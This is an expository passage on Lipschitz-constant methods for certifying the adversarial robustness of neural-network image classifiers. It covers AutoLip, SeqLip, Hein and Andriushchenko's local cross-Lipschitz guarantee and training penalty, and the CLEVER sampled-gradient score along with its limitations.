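Because the exact constant is infeasible to compute for large networks, Scaman and Virmaux proposed two algorithms for bounding it. AutoLip extends the product bound to any function that a computer evaluates as a series of simple steps. For each step, it takes the largest possible rate of change with respect to each earlier result, multiplies it by the bound already found for that result, and adds up these products. For a plain chain of layers, this gives the product bound. Where a calculation branches and joins again, AutoLip adds the bounds for the branches. For example, in the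 function ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω sin x|, the first term has a slope of at most 1/2 and the second at most 1/2 + ω, so AutoLip returns 1 + ω, which is exact.

SeqLip is designed for plain chains of layers, to recover the tightness that the product bound loses between one layer and the next. It first allows every activation pattern, even those no input produces. This can only raise the result, so it is still an upper bound. Searching all patterns of a deep network at once would take far too long, so SeqLip splits the network into pieces that can be searched separately.

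SeqLip cuts the network at each middle layer using the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the coordinate axes and a second rotation. It splits the stretch into two equal factors, the square roots of the singular values, and assigns one to the piece before the cut and one to the piece after. It does not split the first and last layers. Each piece then has one layer of ReLU units in the middle, and SeqLip searches for the on-off pattern that gives the piece its largest norm. The product of these maxima bounds the network's Lipschitz constant.

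On the two diagonal layers, SeqLip gives the correct value of 1. It also gives 1 for any number of absolute-value blocks in sequence, because every piece has a norm of 1, so the factor of 2ⁿ disappears. It still gives 2 for the function with biases of −1, because it allows an activation pattern in which both units are on, even though no input can produce that pattern. Huster and colleagues found the same weakness in a bound for two-layer networks that also maximises over all patterns. SeqLip is also still a global bound, so it can't remove the slack caused by steep regions far from the data.

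How much SeqLip gains depends on the alignment of singular vectors. Let u be the direction in which a layer's most-stretched output leaves it, and v the direction that the next layer stretches most. If both layers stretch one direction far more than all others, SeqLip multiplies the product bound by roughly

the largest value of |σ₁u₁v₁ + σ₂u₂v₂ + … + σₙuₙvₙ|,

where each σ is 0 for a unit that is off and 1 for a unit that is on. If u and v are unrelated random directions, about half of the terms are positive and half negative. With every unit on they nearly cancel. The worst pattern keeps only the terms of one sign, and Scaman and Virmaux prove that the sum then approaches 1/π, or about 0.32, as the layer gets wider. Five layers have four rows of ReLU units between them, so in this ideal case the bound shrinks by a factor of π⁴, or about 97.

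SeqLip gives a true upper bound only if the search over patterns is complete. Scaman and Virmaux could try every pattern for layers with up to about 20 units, which means up to about a million patterns. For wider layers they used a greedy search, which may miss the best pattern and so give too low a value. Its error was at most 1% on layers small enough to check against the full search, but this doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on larger ones. For the largest layers they also kept only the 200 largest singular values, and dropping the rest can only lower the result.

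### From small networks to AlexNet

Scaman and Virmaux first trained networks with 20 units per layer on a synthetic function of two inputs. With so few inputs, they could search a fine grid for the steepest slope. The steepest slope they found is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and they consider this bound a very good approximation in two dimensions.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope on the grid | Steepest slope at a data point |
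|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 | 4.36 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 | 6.77 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 10.04 |

With ten layers, the product bound is more than 1,100 times the steepest slope on the grid, and the SeqLip bound is 144 times that slope. The steepest slope on the grid is never more than 1.7 times the steepest at a data point. So in these networks, steeper slopes away from the data explain little of the overshoot, although the grid covers only a limited region. Most of the overshoot must come from how the layers and activation patterns fit together.

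SeqLip improves the ten-layer bound by a factor of 7.8, compared with π⁹, or about 29,800, in the ideal case. Real layers usually stretch many directions by similar amounts, so a perturbation that misses the direction the next layer stretches most may still lie along one it stretches almost as much. Training also adjusts the layers together, so their singular vectors aren't independent.

On convolutional digit networks, the greedy version of SeqLip halved the product bound for a four-layer network, from 174 to 86. For ten layers, it lowered the bound from 4.5 million to 820,000, but the steepest slope a randomised search found was 107.8. The true constant is probably higher than that, because the same search missed steeper slopes in the two-input networks, but the gap between 107.8 and 820,000 is still very large.

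For AlexNet, AutoLip estimated a Lipschitz constant of 3.62 × 10⁷ and greedy SeqLip estimated 5.45 × 10⁶. AutoLip's figure is about 46 times the product of the 2013 bounds, which Scaman and Virmaux attribute to having used different trained weights. They call the SeqLip figure an "upper bound approximation" because it relies on the greedy search and the 200 singular values.

The AutoLip figure isn't a proven upper bound either. Like the 2013 product, it leaves out the factors for overlapping max-pooling, which would raise it to about 2.9 × 10⁸. Scaman and Virmaux also computed the layers' spectral norms by power iteration, so the computed norms may be slightly too low.

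Scaman and Virmaux left open whether AlexNet's true constant is close to these values or far below them. Jordan and Dimakis measured the error on much smaller networks, with three hidden layers of 20 units, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They computed the exact constant for inputs within 0.1 of an image in the maximum norm. On average, the product bound was 3.1 times that value, and SeqLip, which they class as a heuristic, was 2.2 times. Both methods estimate a global constant, so some of this excess comes from comparing them with a local one.

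### Networks with random weights

For networks with random weights, mathematicians can say how the true constant grows with depth. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study networks with d inputs, one output and L hidden layers of n units each. The biases are zero. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 2/n, except in the last layer, where the variance is 1. This is close to how engineers often initialise a network before training. If the layers are wide enough, then with high probability the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is

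√(d · ln(eL)), up to a constant factor.

The product bound for the same networks looks entirely different. A square matrix of size n with entries of variance 2/n has a spectral norm near 2√2, or 2.83, when n is large. The first layer contributes about √2 if n is much larger than d, and the last about √n. The product bound is therefore roughly

√2 · 2.83^(L−1) · √n.

Going from one hidden layer to ten at the same width multiplies the product bound by about 11,600, but the theorem's estimate by only 1.8. The product bound also increases with layer width, which doesn't appear in the theorem's estimate.

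On average, the weights of such a layer double the squared length of a vector and the ReLU halves it again, so a typical perturbation keeps its length. The factor of 2.83 applies only to the direction the layer stretches most. The next layer has independent weights and its own most-stretched direction, so a perturbation is unlikely to be stretched that much repeatedly.

*Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) showed that the constant is of order √d for one hidden layer, but its upper bound for deeper networks grew exponentially with depth, so it did not yet rule out exponential growth in the constant itself. For networks with biases drawn from common distributions, such as a Gaussian with mean zero, Dirksen and colleagues also give an upper bound of order √d · (√L + √(ln n)), which grows far more slowly than the product bound.

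The theorem requires very wide layers, with at least on the order of d · L⁶ · ln(eL) units each. For 784 inputs and ten hidden layers, that is about 2.6 billion units per layer, ignoring an unspecified constant factor. The theorem also describes networks before training, but when Jordan and Dimakis followed a small network through training, the errors of the estimation methods they compared grew as training went on.

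## Hein and Andriushchenko's local guarantee of 2017

An ideal classifier would be nearly flat around each image and steep only where the class changes. Its global Lipschitz constant would reflect only those steep regions, even for an image far from all of them. Hein and Andriushchenko gave this as their reason for measuring the slope only within a ball around the input.

Hein and Andriushchenko also measured the slope of the lead, the difference between two classes' scores, instead of adding up the slopes of the two scores. Suppose the scores are 50x + 1 and 50x − 1. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 50, so these constants alone allow the lead to fall by as much as 100 per unit of distance. But the lead is 2 everywhere, so its cross-Lipschitz constant is 0. The local cross-Lipschitz constant is the same quantity computed only over a ball around the input.

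### The theorem and its proof

Let g be the lead of the predicted class over one rival, and let K(R) be the local cross-Lipschitz constant, which is the largest value of ‖∇g(y)‖ for any y within a distance R of the input x. The gradient's norm is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. Theorem 2.1 of Hein and Andriushchenko's paper gives the certified radius against this rival as

the largest value, over all R > 0, of min{ R, g(x) / K(R) }.

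With several rivals, the smallest of their ratios takes the place of g(x)/K(R).

The proof follows the straight line from x to the perturbed input x + δ. The total change in g is the integral of its slope along that line:

g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∫₀¹ ⟨∇g(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt.

For the rival to catch up, the integral has to reach −g(x) or less. Hölder's inequality says that the product ⟨∇g, δ⟩ is never larger in size than ‖∇g‖ · ‖δ‖, so a perturbation that changes the prediction must satisfy

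g(x) ≤ ‖δ‖ · ∫₀¹ ‖∇g(x + tδ)‖ dt.

The integral is now the average steepness along the line. It depends on δ, which is unknown, so Hein and Andriushchenko replace it with the maximum steepness K(R) over the ball. Any perturbation inside the ball that changes the prediction must then be at least g(x)/K(R) in size.

This argument doesn't cover perturbations that leave the ball, where the function may be much steeper, so the certified radius can't exceed R. A larger ball raises this cap, but it can also include steeper regions, which lower the ratio. The argument holds for every R, so the user can pick the one that gives the largest certified radius.

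### A worked example

Suppose the input is a single number and the lead is

g(x) = 2 − 10 · ReLU(x − 1).

The lead is 2 from x = 0 to x = 1, then falls with slope 10 and reaches zero at x = 1.2, so the true distance from x = 0 to the boundary is 1.2.

The global constant is 10, so it certifies a radius of 2/10 = 0.2. The slope is zero within a distance of 1, so the ratio g(x)/K(R) puts no limit on the perturbation there. Only the cap applies, and it gives a certified radius of 1.0. Without the cap, the formula would certify every distance, including those beyond 1.2. The best choice is R = 1, because any larger ball contains part of the steep stretch, which raises K(R) to 10 and lowers the ratio to 0.2.

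The certificate falls 0.2 short because it uses the maximum steepness instead of the average. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, recovered some of this loss by adding up the local constants of growing balls. In the example, these constants are 0 up to a distance of 1 and 10 beyond it, so at distance R ≥ 1 the lead has fallen by at most 10 · (R − 1). This is less than 2 until R = 1.2, so the certificate is exact. In their experiments, they approximated the sum from above in 30 steps, which keeps the certificate sound.

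The local theorem also fixes the problem in the earlier one-pixel example, where a steep stretch at impossible brightness values cut the certified radius to 0.005. A ball of radius 0.5 excludes that stretch, so the local radius is 0.5, the true distance. If the ball contains steep places that are not valid images, Hein and Andriushchenko allow them to be left out of the maximum.

Strictly speaking, both examples need Weng and colleagues' extension to ReLU, because Theorem 2.1 requires a gradient that varies continuously. Hein and Andriushchenko themselves used softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU:

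softplus(z) = log(1 + e^(10z)) / 10.

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1 around z = 0. When softplus replaces ReLU in the worked example, the lead reaches zero at about 1.19 and the theorem certifies about 0.88, while the global constant still certifies only 0.2.

### The bound for one hidden layer

Applying the theorem to a real network requires K(R) or an upper bound on it. Hein and Andriushchenko derived an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and the Euclidean norm (Proposition 2.2).

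Let u_r be the vector of weights leading into hidden unit r, and a_r the difference between the unit's weights to the two classes. The gradient of the lead is the sum of the vectors a_r · u_r, each multiplied by the current slope s_r of its unit. Its squared length is a sum over all pairs of hidden units:

‖∇g‖² = Σ a_r a_m ⟨u_r, u_m⟩ · s_r s_m.

Only the slopes s_r depend on the input. Within a ball of radius R, the input to unit r changes by at most R · ‖u_r‖. Softplus gets steeper as its input grows, so the smallest and largest inputs in this range give the smallest and largest s_r. The bound sums over all pairs of units, using the largest slopes where the weight term a_r a_m ⟨u_r, u_m⟩ is positive and the smallest where it is negative, then takes the square root.

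Suppose the lead is a constant plus the outputs of three hidden units, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point at −60, 0 and 60 degrees in a plane. Suppose also that the softplus is so steep that each slope is practically 0 or 1. With R = 0.5, all three units stay on around the point (2, 0), and the local bound is 2, which is exact. All three stay off around (−2, 0), where the local bound is 0. The product bound is 2.12 at both points.

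For a very large ball, however, the bound of Proposition 2.2 rises to √5, or about 2.24, which is worse than the product bound. It treats the negative term for the pair at −60 and 60 degrees as if one of the two units were off, while the positive terms count both as on, and no input can satisfy both assumptions. The smaller of the two bounds is always sound.

A network with 1,024 hidden units has about a million such pairs. Hein and Andriushchenko wrote that the technique works in principle for any number of layers, but would require considering almost every path through the network separately. With two hidden layers of 1,024 units, about a million paths lead from each input to each output, and squaring the gradient produces about 10¹² pairs of paths. A third hidden layer raises the number of pairs to about 10¹⁸.

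### Local and global radii compared

Hein and Andriushchenko trained networks with 1,024 softplus units on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each test image they computed a certified radius from Proposition 2.2, using a binary search to find the best R. (The paper says that the bound on the local constant decreases as R grows. By its own formula the bound increases, and it is the ratio g(x)/K(R) that decreases. The search needs only that the ratio moves in one direction.)

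Hein and Andriushchenko compared this local radius with a global one, which they computed from the slightly tighter form of the product bound that Tsuzuku and colleagues later described. The table gives the average ratio of the global radius to the local one for networks trained in four ways. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off random units during training, and the cross-Lipschitz penalty is their own method.

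| Data | No regularisation | Dropout | Weight decay | Cross-Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The paper's claim that local guarantees are "up to eight times better" comes from the lowest of these ratios, since 1/0.13 is about 7.7. For the MNIST network without regularisation, the same calculation gives a factor of only about 1.4. The local radius was larger in every setting.

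A factor of eight would barely narrow the gap for AlexNet, where the product-bound radius and the attack distance differed by a factor of about 280,000. But the global bound for a network with one hidden layer multiplies only two norms, so it tends to overestimate the Lipschitz constant by less. Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

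### How far the guarantees fell short of the attacks

A certified radius eight times larger than another can still be small, so Hein and Andriushchenko also attacked their classifiers to see how much larger the certified radii could be. Their attack replaces the classifier's scores with a linear approximation at the image and finds the smallest change that would flip the approximate prediction while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the size of that change until the real prediction flips.

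For the neural networks, they plotted the average certified radii and attack distances and described them as "not too far away" from each other. They gave exact figures only for kernel classifiers, which score an image by its similarity to each training image and for which they had derived a separate bound. Hein and Andriushchenko reported these averages for MNIST, in the Euclidean norm:

| Kernel classifier | Test error | Attack distance | Certified radius |
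|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 |
| Standard regularisation | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 |

The attack distances are between 33 and 69 times the certified radii. Compared with standard regularisation, the cross-Lipschitz penalty increased the attack distance by more than half but reduced the certified radius, so which classifier ranks as more robust depends on the measure used.

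Part of the gap may come from the attack, since attacks can overestimate the minimum adversarial distortion. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, measured this error for a different, widely used attack on a traffic-sign network. Their training method let them compute the exact minimum distortion for 12,596 of 12,630 test images. The attack's result was at least 10% too large for 2,330 of these images, and at least 20% too large for 1,145. If errors on the kernel classifiers were of similar size, nearly all of the gap there comes from the guarantee. Hein and Andriushchenko said that their kernel bound is not very tight, because it takes the worst case separately for each pair of training images.

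Croce and colleagues also give figures for an ordinary MNIST network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units. The network misclassified 9.7% of the test images, either without an attack or when attacked within a Euclidean radius of 0.3. A newer certification method, which doesn't use Lipschitz constants, could not certify 66.3% of the images at that radius. For more than half of the images, it therefore remained unknown whether an adversarial example existed within the radius.

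### Training with a cross-Lipschitz penalty

A tighter bound can't make a fragile network robust. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore changed the training as well, adding a penalty to the usual loss:

the average of ‖∇f_l(x) − ∇f_m(x)‖² over all training images x and all pairs of classes l and m,

where f_l is the score of class l. The usual loss already rewards a large lead for the correct class, and the penalty discourages steep leads. Together they push up the ratio that determines the certified radius. A network can't get around this by multiplying all of its scores by ten, because the penalty then grows a hundredfold.

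Hein and Andriushchenko cite a gradient penalty from as early as 1992. Theirs applies to the gradients of differences between class scores, so adding the same function to every score changes neither the loss nor the penalty. *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness* (2020) showed that several other gradient and curvature penalties also favour small local cross-Lipschitz constants when there are two classes.

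The penalty alone guarantees nothing, because it measures the slope only at the training images. In the worked example, the slope at x = 0 is zero and would still be zero if the steep stretch began at 0.01 instead of 1. One reviewer of Hein and Andriushchenko's paper asked how adversarial examples could exist where the gradient is small, and added, "yes, we can. I have tried!" Theorem 2.1 is consistent with this, since it requires a small gradient throughout the ball.

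The penalty also includes comparisons that don't affect the certificate. Ten classes form 45 pairs, but only nine pairs include the predicted class. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) describes an alternative that always compares other classes with the correct one and gives more weight to those with a substantial probability.

On MNIST, the penalty increased both the certified radii and the attack distances, with test error similar to or better than that of weight decay and dropout. For one image of a 1, the attack needed a change of 1.2 to fool the network trained with weight decay and 1.1 for the one trained with dropout. Both altered images still clearly showed a 1. The network trained with the penalty switched its label to 8 only at a change of 2.6, when the image looked like something between a 1 and an 8, so the new label was defensible.

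When the CIFAR-10 training images included randomly rotated, cropped and recoloured copies, the penalty did well on test error and attack distance, but the certified radii were not significantly better. Hein and Andriushchenko suspected that a network with one hidden layer was too weak for these photographs. On German traffic signs, the penalty increased the attack distance compared with weight decay, but a network trained with dropout matched that distance and classified the signs considerably more accurately.

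Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, improved both the certified radii and the attack distances on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) compared it with the cross-Lipschitz penalty and a variant that also accounts for curvature, but only by testing them against attacks, which doesn't certify robustness. On MNIST, all three performed well against smaller perturbations, and the curvature variant did better than the cross-Lipschitz penalty against larger ones. The variant also beat the original penalty on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

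### Deep networks

The penalty needs only gradients at the training images, and software can compute these for a network of any depth. Hein and Andriushchenko applied it to residual networks with 32 trainable layers, in which shortcut connections carry signals past some of the layers. The penalty made training on CIFAR-10 about ten times slower. Compared with weight decay and dropout, it increased the attack distance by a factor of two to three but made test accuracy slightly worse.

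Hein and Andriushchenko had no lower bound for these networks and could report only the attack distances, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. The attack chooses its direction from the gradient at the image, and the penalty acts on the same gradients. A longer attack distance may therefore mean that the decision boundary has moved away, or that the attack has become worse at finding the shortest path to it.

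Depth remained an obstacle for other methods too. Croce and colleagues applied the certification method they had used on the network with one hidden layer to an ordinarily trained network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. It certified none of the MNIST images at radius 0.3, although only 3.1% of them were already misclassified or successfully attacked.

Hein and Andriushchenko ended their paper by calling tight lower bounds for deep networks a major open problem. Researchers have since developed local bounds for deeper networks. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, presents one that is efficient enough to compute during training.

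## How CLEVER estimates robustness from sampled gradients

Hein and Andriushchenko's local guarantee needs the largest gradient norm in a ball, which they could bound only for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, most researchers reported how far an attack had to move an image. Weng and colleagues objected that this distance depends on the attack as well as the network. In their own experiments, 50 steps of one attack were enough to fool most of their networks on every image. But networks trained with defensive distillation needed 250 steps on CIFAR-10 and 500 on MNIST, so stopping at 50 would have overstated their robustness.

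CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), a score introduced in 2018, was designed to work for any classifier without depending on a particular attack. This included networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At the time, exact methods could take hours to check one image on a network of a few hundred units, and useful lower bounds existed only for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, according to *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). CLEVER avoids this difficulty by estimating the local Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients instead of bounding it.

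### The algorithm

Take an image x, its predicted class and one rival class, and let g be the lead of the first over the second. CLEVER then works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 points at random from the ball of radius R around x.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of g by backpropagation, the standard procedure for finding a network's gradients, and take its dual norm.
3. Keep the largest of the 1,024 norms.
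4. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This family of curves has a right end-point, a value that the quantity cannot exceed. Call the fitted end-point â.
6. Report the smaller of g(x)/â and R.

The last step computes the targeted score for one rival class by substituting the estimated Lipschitz constant for the true one in the local guarantee. For the untargeted score, the algorithm runs once for every rival class and keeps the smallest result.

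Each run computes 512,000 gradients in 500 batches. On one graphics card of the time, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, a small ImageNet network, 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50 and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3. A full run on ResNet-50 takes about 42 minutes for one image and one rival, and running it for all 999 rivals would take about 29 days. On ImageNet, Weng and colleagues computed only targeted scores, for three rivals per image. They found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score as 500, and suggested starting with a small number and doubling it until the score settles.

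The radius R was 5 in every experiment, which is large for these images. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. For MNIST's 784 inputs, 99% of points drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius 5 are more than 4.97 away from the image. The average untargeted scores in the table below are all under 1, so a radius of 1 would have been enough for averages of that size, and the true local constant is never higher on a smaller ball. In the maximum norm, a radius of 5 lets every pixel change by up to five times its permitted range. The published algorithm doesn't exclude invalid images, so only about one in ten pixels of a sampled point would have a valid brightness.

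### From batch maxima to an end-point

The largest gradient norm in the sample, which is the simplest estimate of the local constant, can be far too low. Suppose the true maximum is 1 and the probability of a norm above 1 − t is t¹⁰, which makes values near the maximum very rare. The largest of 1,024 norms then averages about 0.52, and the largest of all 512,000 averages only about 0.74. CLEVER uses the spread of the batch maxima to estimate how far the true maximum lies above them.

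The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the reason for expecting a particular kind of curve. It does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Take the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution, and shift and rescale it as n grows. If its distribution settles into a fixed shape that isn't just a single point, that shape belongs to one of three families. The Fréchet family arises from quantities with heavy tails, where enormous values turn up now and then. The Gumbel family arises from thinner tails, such as that of the normal distribution. The reverse Weibull family arises from many quantities with a ceiling, and its formula contains the ceiling a explicitly:

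probability that the maximum is at most y = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, and 1 from a upwards.

Here b sets the width of the curve and c sets its shape. Fitting means choosing the a, b and c that make the observed maxima most probable. The fitted a cannot lie below the largest observed maximum, because the curve assigns zero probability to values above a.

A network with a finite Lipschitz constant has an upper bound on its gradient norm, so Weng and colleagues conclude that the reverse Weibull family is the right one for the maximum of the sampled gradient norms. The bound rules out the Fréchet family but not the Gumbel family, which can also arise from a bounded quantity if values near the bound are rare enough.

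ReLU networks raise a different problem, because their gradient takes only finitely many values. Weng and colleagues work this out for one hidden layer, where three units with two inputs divide the input space into at most seven regions of constant gradient. With enough draws, a batch will almost certainly include a point from the steepest region that has any volume in the ball, so nearly all the maxima are the same number. For the earlier lead of 2 − 10 · ReLU(x − 1), with x = 0 and R = 5, practically every batch contains a point beyond 1, so all 500 maxima equal 10 and there is no curve to fit. Strictly, the theorem therefore never yields a reverse Weibull limit for a ReLU network. But a large network has so many regions that 1,024 draws may be far too few for this to happen, and a smooth curve may still describe the maxima well, which has to be checked by measurement.

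Weng and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the fitted curve. In their targeted runs on 11 networks, they counted how often the test failed to reject the reverse Weibull distribution at the usual 5% level. The lowest share for any setting was 93.3%, on an MNIST network with bounded ReLU units, whose output has an upper limit. For the other ten networks, the share was at least 98% in every setting and often 100%.

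These shares are higher than a correctly calibrated test would give. At the 5% level, such a test would reject about one sample in twenty even if every sample came from a reverse Weibull distribution. There were probably fewer rejections because the same 500 maxima were used both to fit the curve and to test it, which makes the test lenient. The test also compares the curves where there are data, while CLEVER needs the end-point, which lies beyond the data. The results support the reverse Weibull curve as a reasonable description of the maxima, but they provide much less evidence about the accuracy of â.

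### Why gradients and not slopes between points

Wood and Zhang had already used extreme value theory in 1996 to estimate the Lipschitz constant of functions of one variable. They drew pairs of points, computed the slope between each pair, and fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest slopes. Weng and colleagues tried this on their image classifiers and found that it greatly underestimated the constant. On a convolutional MNIST network with a randomly chosen target class, the slope method gave an average Euclidean score of 9.6 and CLEVER gave 1.2, while an attack needed a distance of only 2.0.

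The number of dimensions explains most of this. The slope between two random points is measured along one random direction, and in 784 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The slope along that direction is typically about 1/28 of the steepest slope, since √784 = 28. The norm of the gradient equals the steepest slope.

The 1996 method is still used for other purposes. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) suggests it for estimating a Lipschitz constant from recorded data. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) applies the same kind of fit to the error of a learned model of motion. The 2020 paper aims to overestimate the constant and computes a standard error along with the end-point, whereas CLEVER divides by the fitted end-point without allowing for error.

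### The extension to ReLU

ReLU networks have no gradient at their kinks. Lemma 3.3 of Weng and colleagues' paper extends the guarantee behind the score to these networks by replacing the largest gradient norm with the largest one-sided slope, taken over every point in the region and every direction of length 1. A one-sided slope is the rate of change when moving away from a point in a given direction, and it exists even at a kink.

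The proof treats the network's output along the straight line between any two points x and y in the region as a function of one variable. This function has finitely many kinks, because a ReLU network has finitely many activation patterns. Between neighbouring kinks it is differentiable, so it changes by at most L times the length of that stretch, where L is the largest one-sided slope. Adding these bounds gives a total change of at most L · ‖x − y‖, as the definition of a Lipschitz constant requires.

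Between −1 and 2, the function |x| falls by 1 up to the kink at zero and then rises by 2. The sizes of these changes add up to 3, which is the length of the interval times the steepest slope, 1. The values at the two ends differ by only 1, which is less than 3, so the inequality holds. A randomly drawn point almost never lands exactly on a kink, so the algorithm can still use ordinary gradients.

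### Scores compared with attack distances

For the untargeted scores, Weng and colleagues used 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out any that the network misclassified. They compared CLEVER with two attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a close adversarial example by optimisation, always found the shorter Euclidean distances. The iterative fast gradient sign method, which takes repeated steps based only on the signs of the gradient's entries, always found the shorter distances in the maximum norm. The table gives the average distance for the better attack and the average CLEVER score.

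| Network | Attack, Euclidean | CLEVER, Euclidean | Attack, maximum norm | CLEVER, maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 | 0.178 | 0.041 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.288 | 0.057 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.283 | 0.063 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.285 | 0.065 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
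| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.285 | 0.130 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

The distilled and bounded-ReLU networks are defended versions of the convolutional ones. Distillation retrains a network on the probabilities that an earlier copy of it assigned to each class.

In the Euclidean norm, the attack distances are on average 1.2 to 3.5 times the CLEVER scores. The corresponding factor for Hein and Andriushchenko's kernel classifiers was between 33 and 69, but those radii were proven, and an unproven estimate can more easily come close to the attack distance. On some individual images, the CLEVER score exceeds the distance of an adversarial example that an attack has found. The gap is wider in the maximum norm, with factors from about 3 to 13. This may be partly because the sampled ball contains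 many impossible pixel values, where the gradient may be steeper than at any real image.

Weng and colleagues read the table as evidence that CLEVER and the attacks rank the networks' robustness similarly. The rankings largely match on CIFAR-10, where distillation raises both the Euclidean score and the attack distance, and bounded ReLU lowers both. They match less well on MNIST. Bounded ReLU raises the Euclidean score from 0.721 to 0.833 while the attack distance falls from 1.500 to 1.337, and the undefended convolutional network has the lowest score of the four but the second-largest attack distance. Neither column gives the true minimum distortion, so we can't tell from the table which ranking is right.

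### Using curvature

CLEVER applies the steepest slope in the ball to the whole path, even if the function is nearly flat at the image. In their follow-up paper, Weng and colleagues tried to recover some of this loss for networks with smooth activation functions. Let b be the length of the gradient at the image itself and a the largest curvature in the ball, measured as the spectral norm of the matrix of second derivatives. At a distance r, the lead has fallen by at most b · r + a · r²/2. Setting this equal to the lead g(x) and solving for r gives

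r = (−b + √(b² + 2a · g(x))) / a,

again capped at R. With a lead of 1, a slope of 1 at the image and a curvature of at most 1, this gives 0.73. The slope could still reach 6 at the edge of a ball of radius 5, and if it did, the original formula would give only 1/6, or about 0.17.

The second-order score is also an estimate, because the gradient at the image is easy to compute exactly but the largest curvature has to be estimated by sampling and the same reverse Weibull fit. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it did not clearly improve on the original score. It was higher than the original for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the target was random. For the least likely class, the original score averaged 0.057 and the second-order score 0.051, compared with an attack distance of 0.310.

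### CLEVER as a diagnostic

Weng and colleagues suggest using the score to check attacks. If an attack succeeds only at a distance much larger than the score, a stronger attack may exist. This hint is particularly useful for a new defence that nobody has yet seriously attacked. But the gap can also be large because the steepest slope in the ball lies far from the path to the nearest boundary, in which case searching for a better attack will find nothing. Luo and colleagues list CLEVER among methods for estimating Lipschitz constants, and *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) includes it among robustness metrics.

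CLEVER's speed remains an attraction. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for several robustness measures on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The paper's version of CLEVER ran three to six times as fast as two standard attacks. On CIFAR-10, it ranked four networks in the same order as a separate estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The same network was most robust by CLEVER and by both attacks, but CLEVER ranked a vision transformer above a ResNet, although both attacks succeeded more often against the transformer.

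Zhang and colleagues, though, use the name CLEVER for the gradient norm alone, whereas the original score divides the lead by that norm. Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same number therefore changes their version but not the original. In *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) replace the sampling with one gradient and one curvature term to predict how much work an attack will take. They don't present the result as a certified radius.

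Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) depart further from the original method in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They list a "CLEVER score" under certified robustness metrics, but compute it by averaging the distances between 100 test samples from a class. The calculation uses neither gradients nor the classifier, so the same samples would give the same score for a robust network and a fragile one.

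## Why a CLEVER score is not a proof

### Which way the error goes

A sampled maximum can only match or underestimate the local Lipschitz constant, so any error overstates the network's robustness. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues note in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) that this holds whether the algorithm spreads its points evenly or concentrates them where the gradients look steepest.

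The largest sampled gradient norm can be lower than the true local Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER uses the end-point of a fitted reverse Weibull distribution as its estimate. This estimate can still be above or below the true constant. The limit theorem behind the fit describes the maximum of n draws as n grows without limit, but CLEVER uses batches of 1,024, and the theorem gives no error bound for a fixed n.

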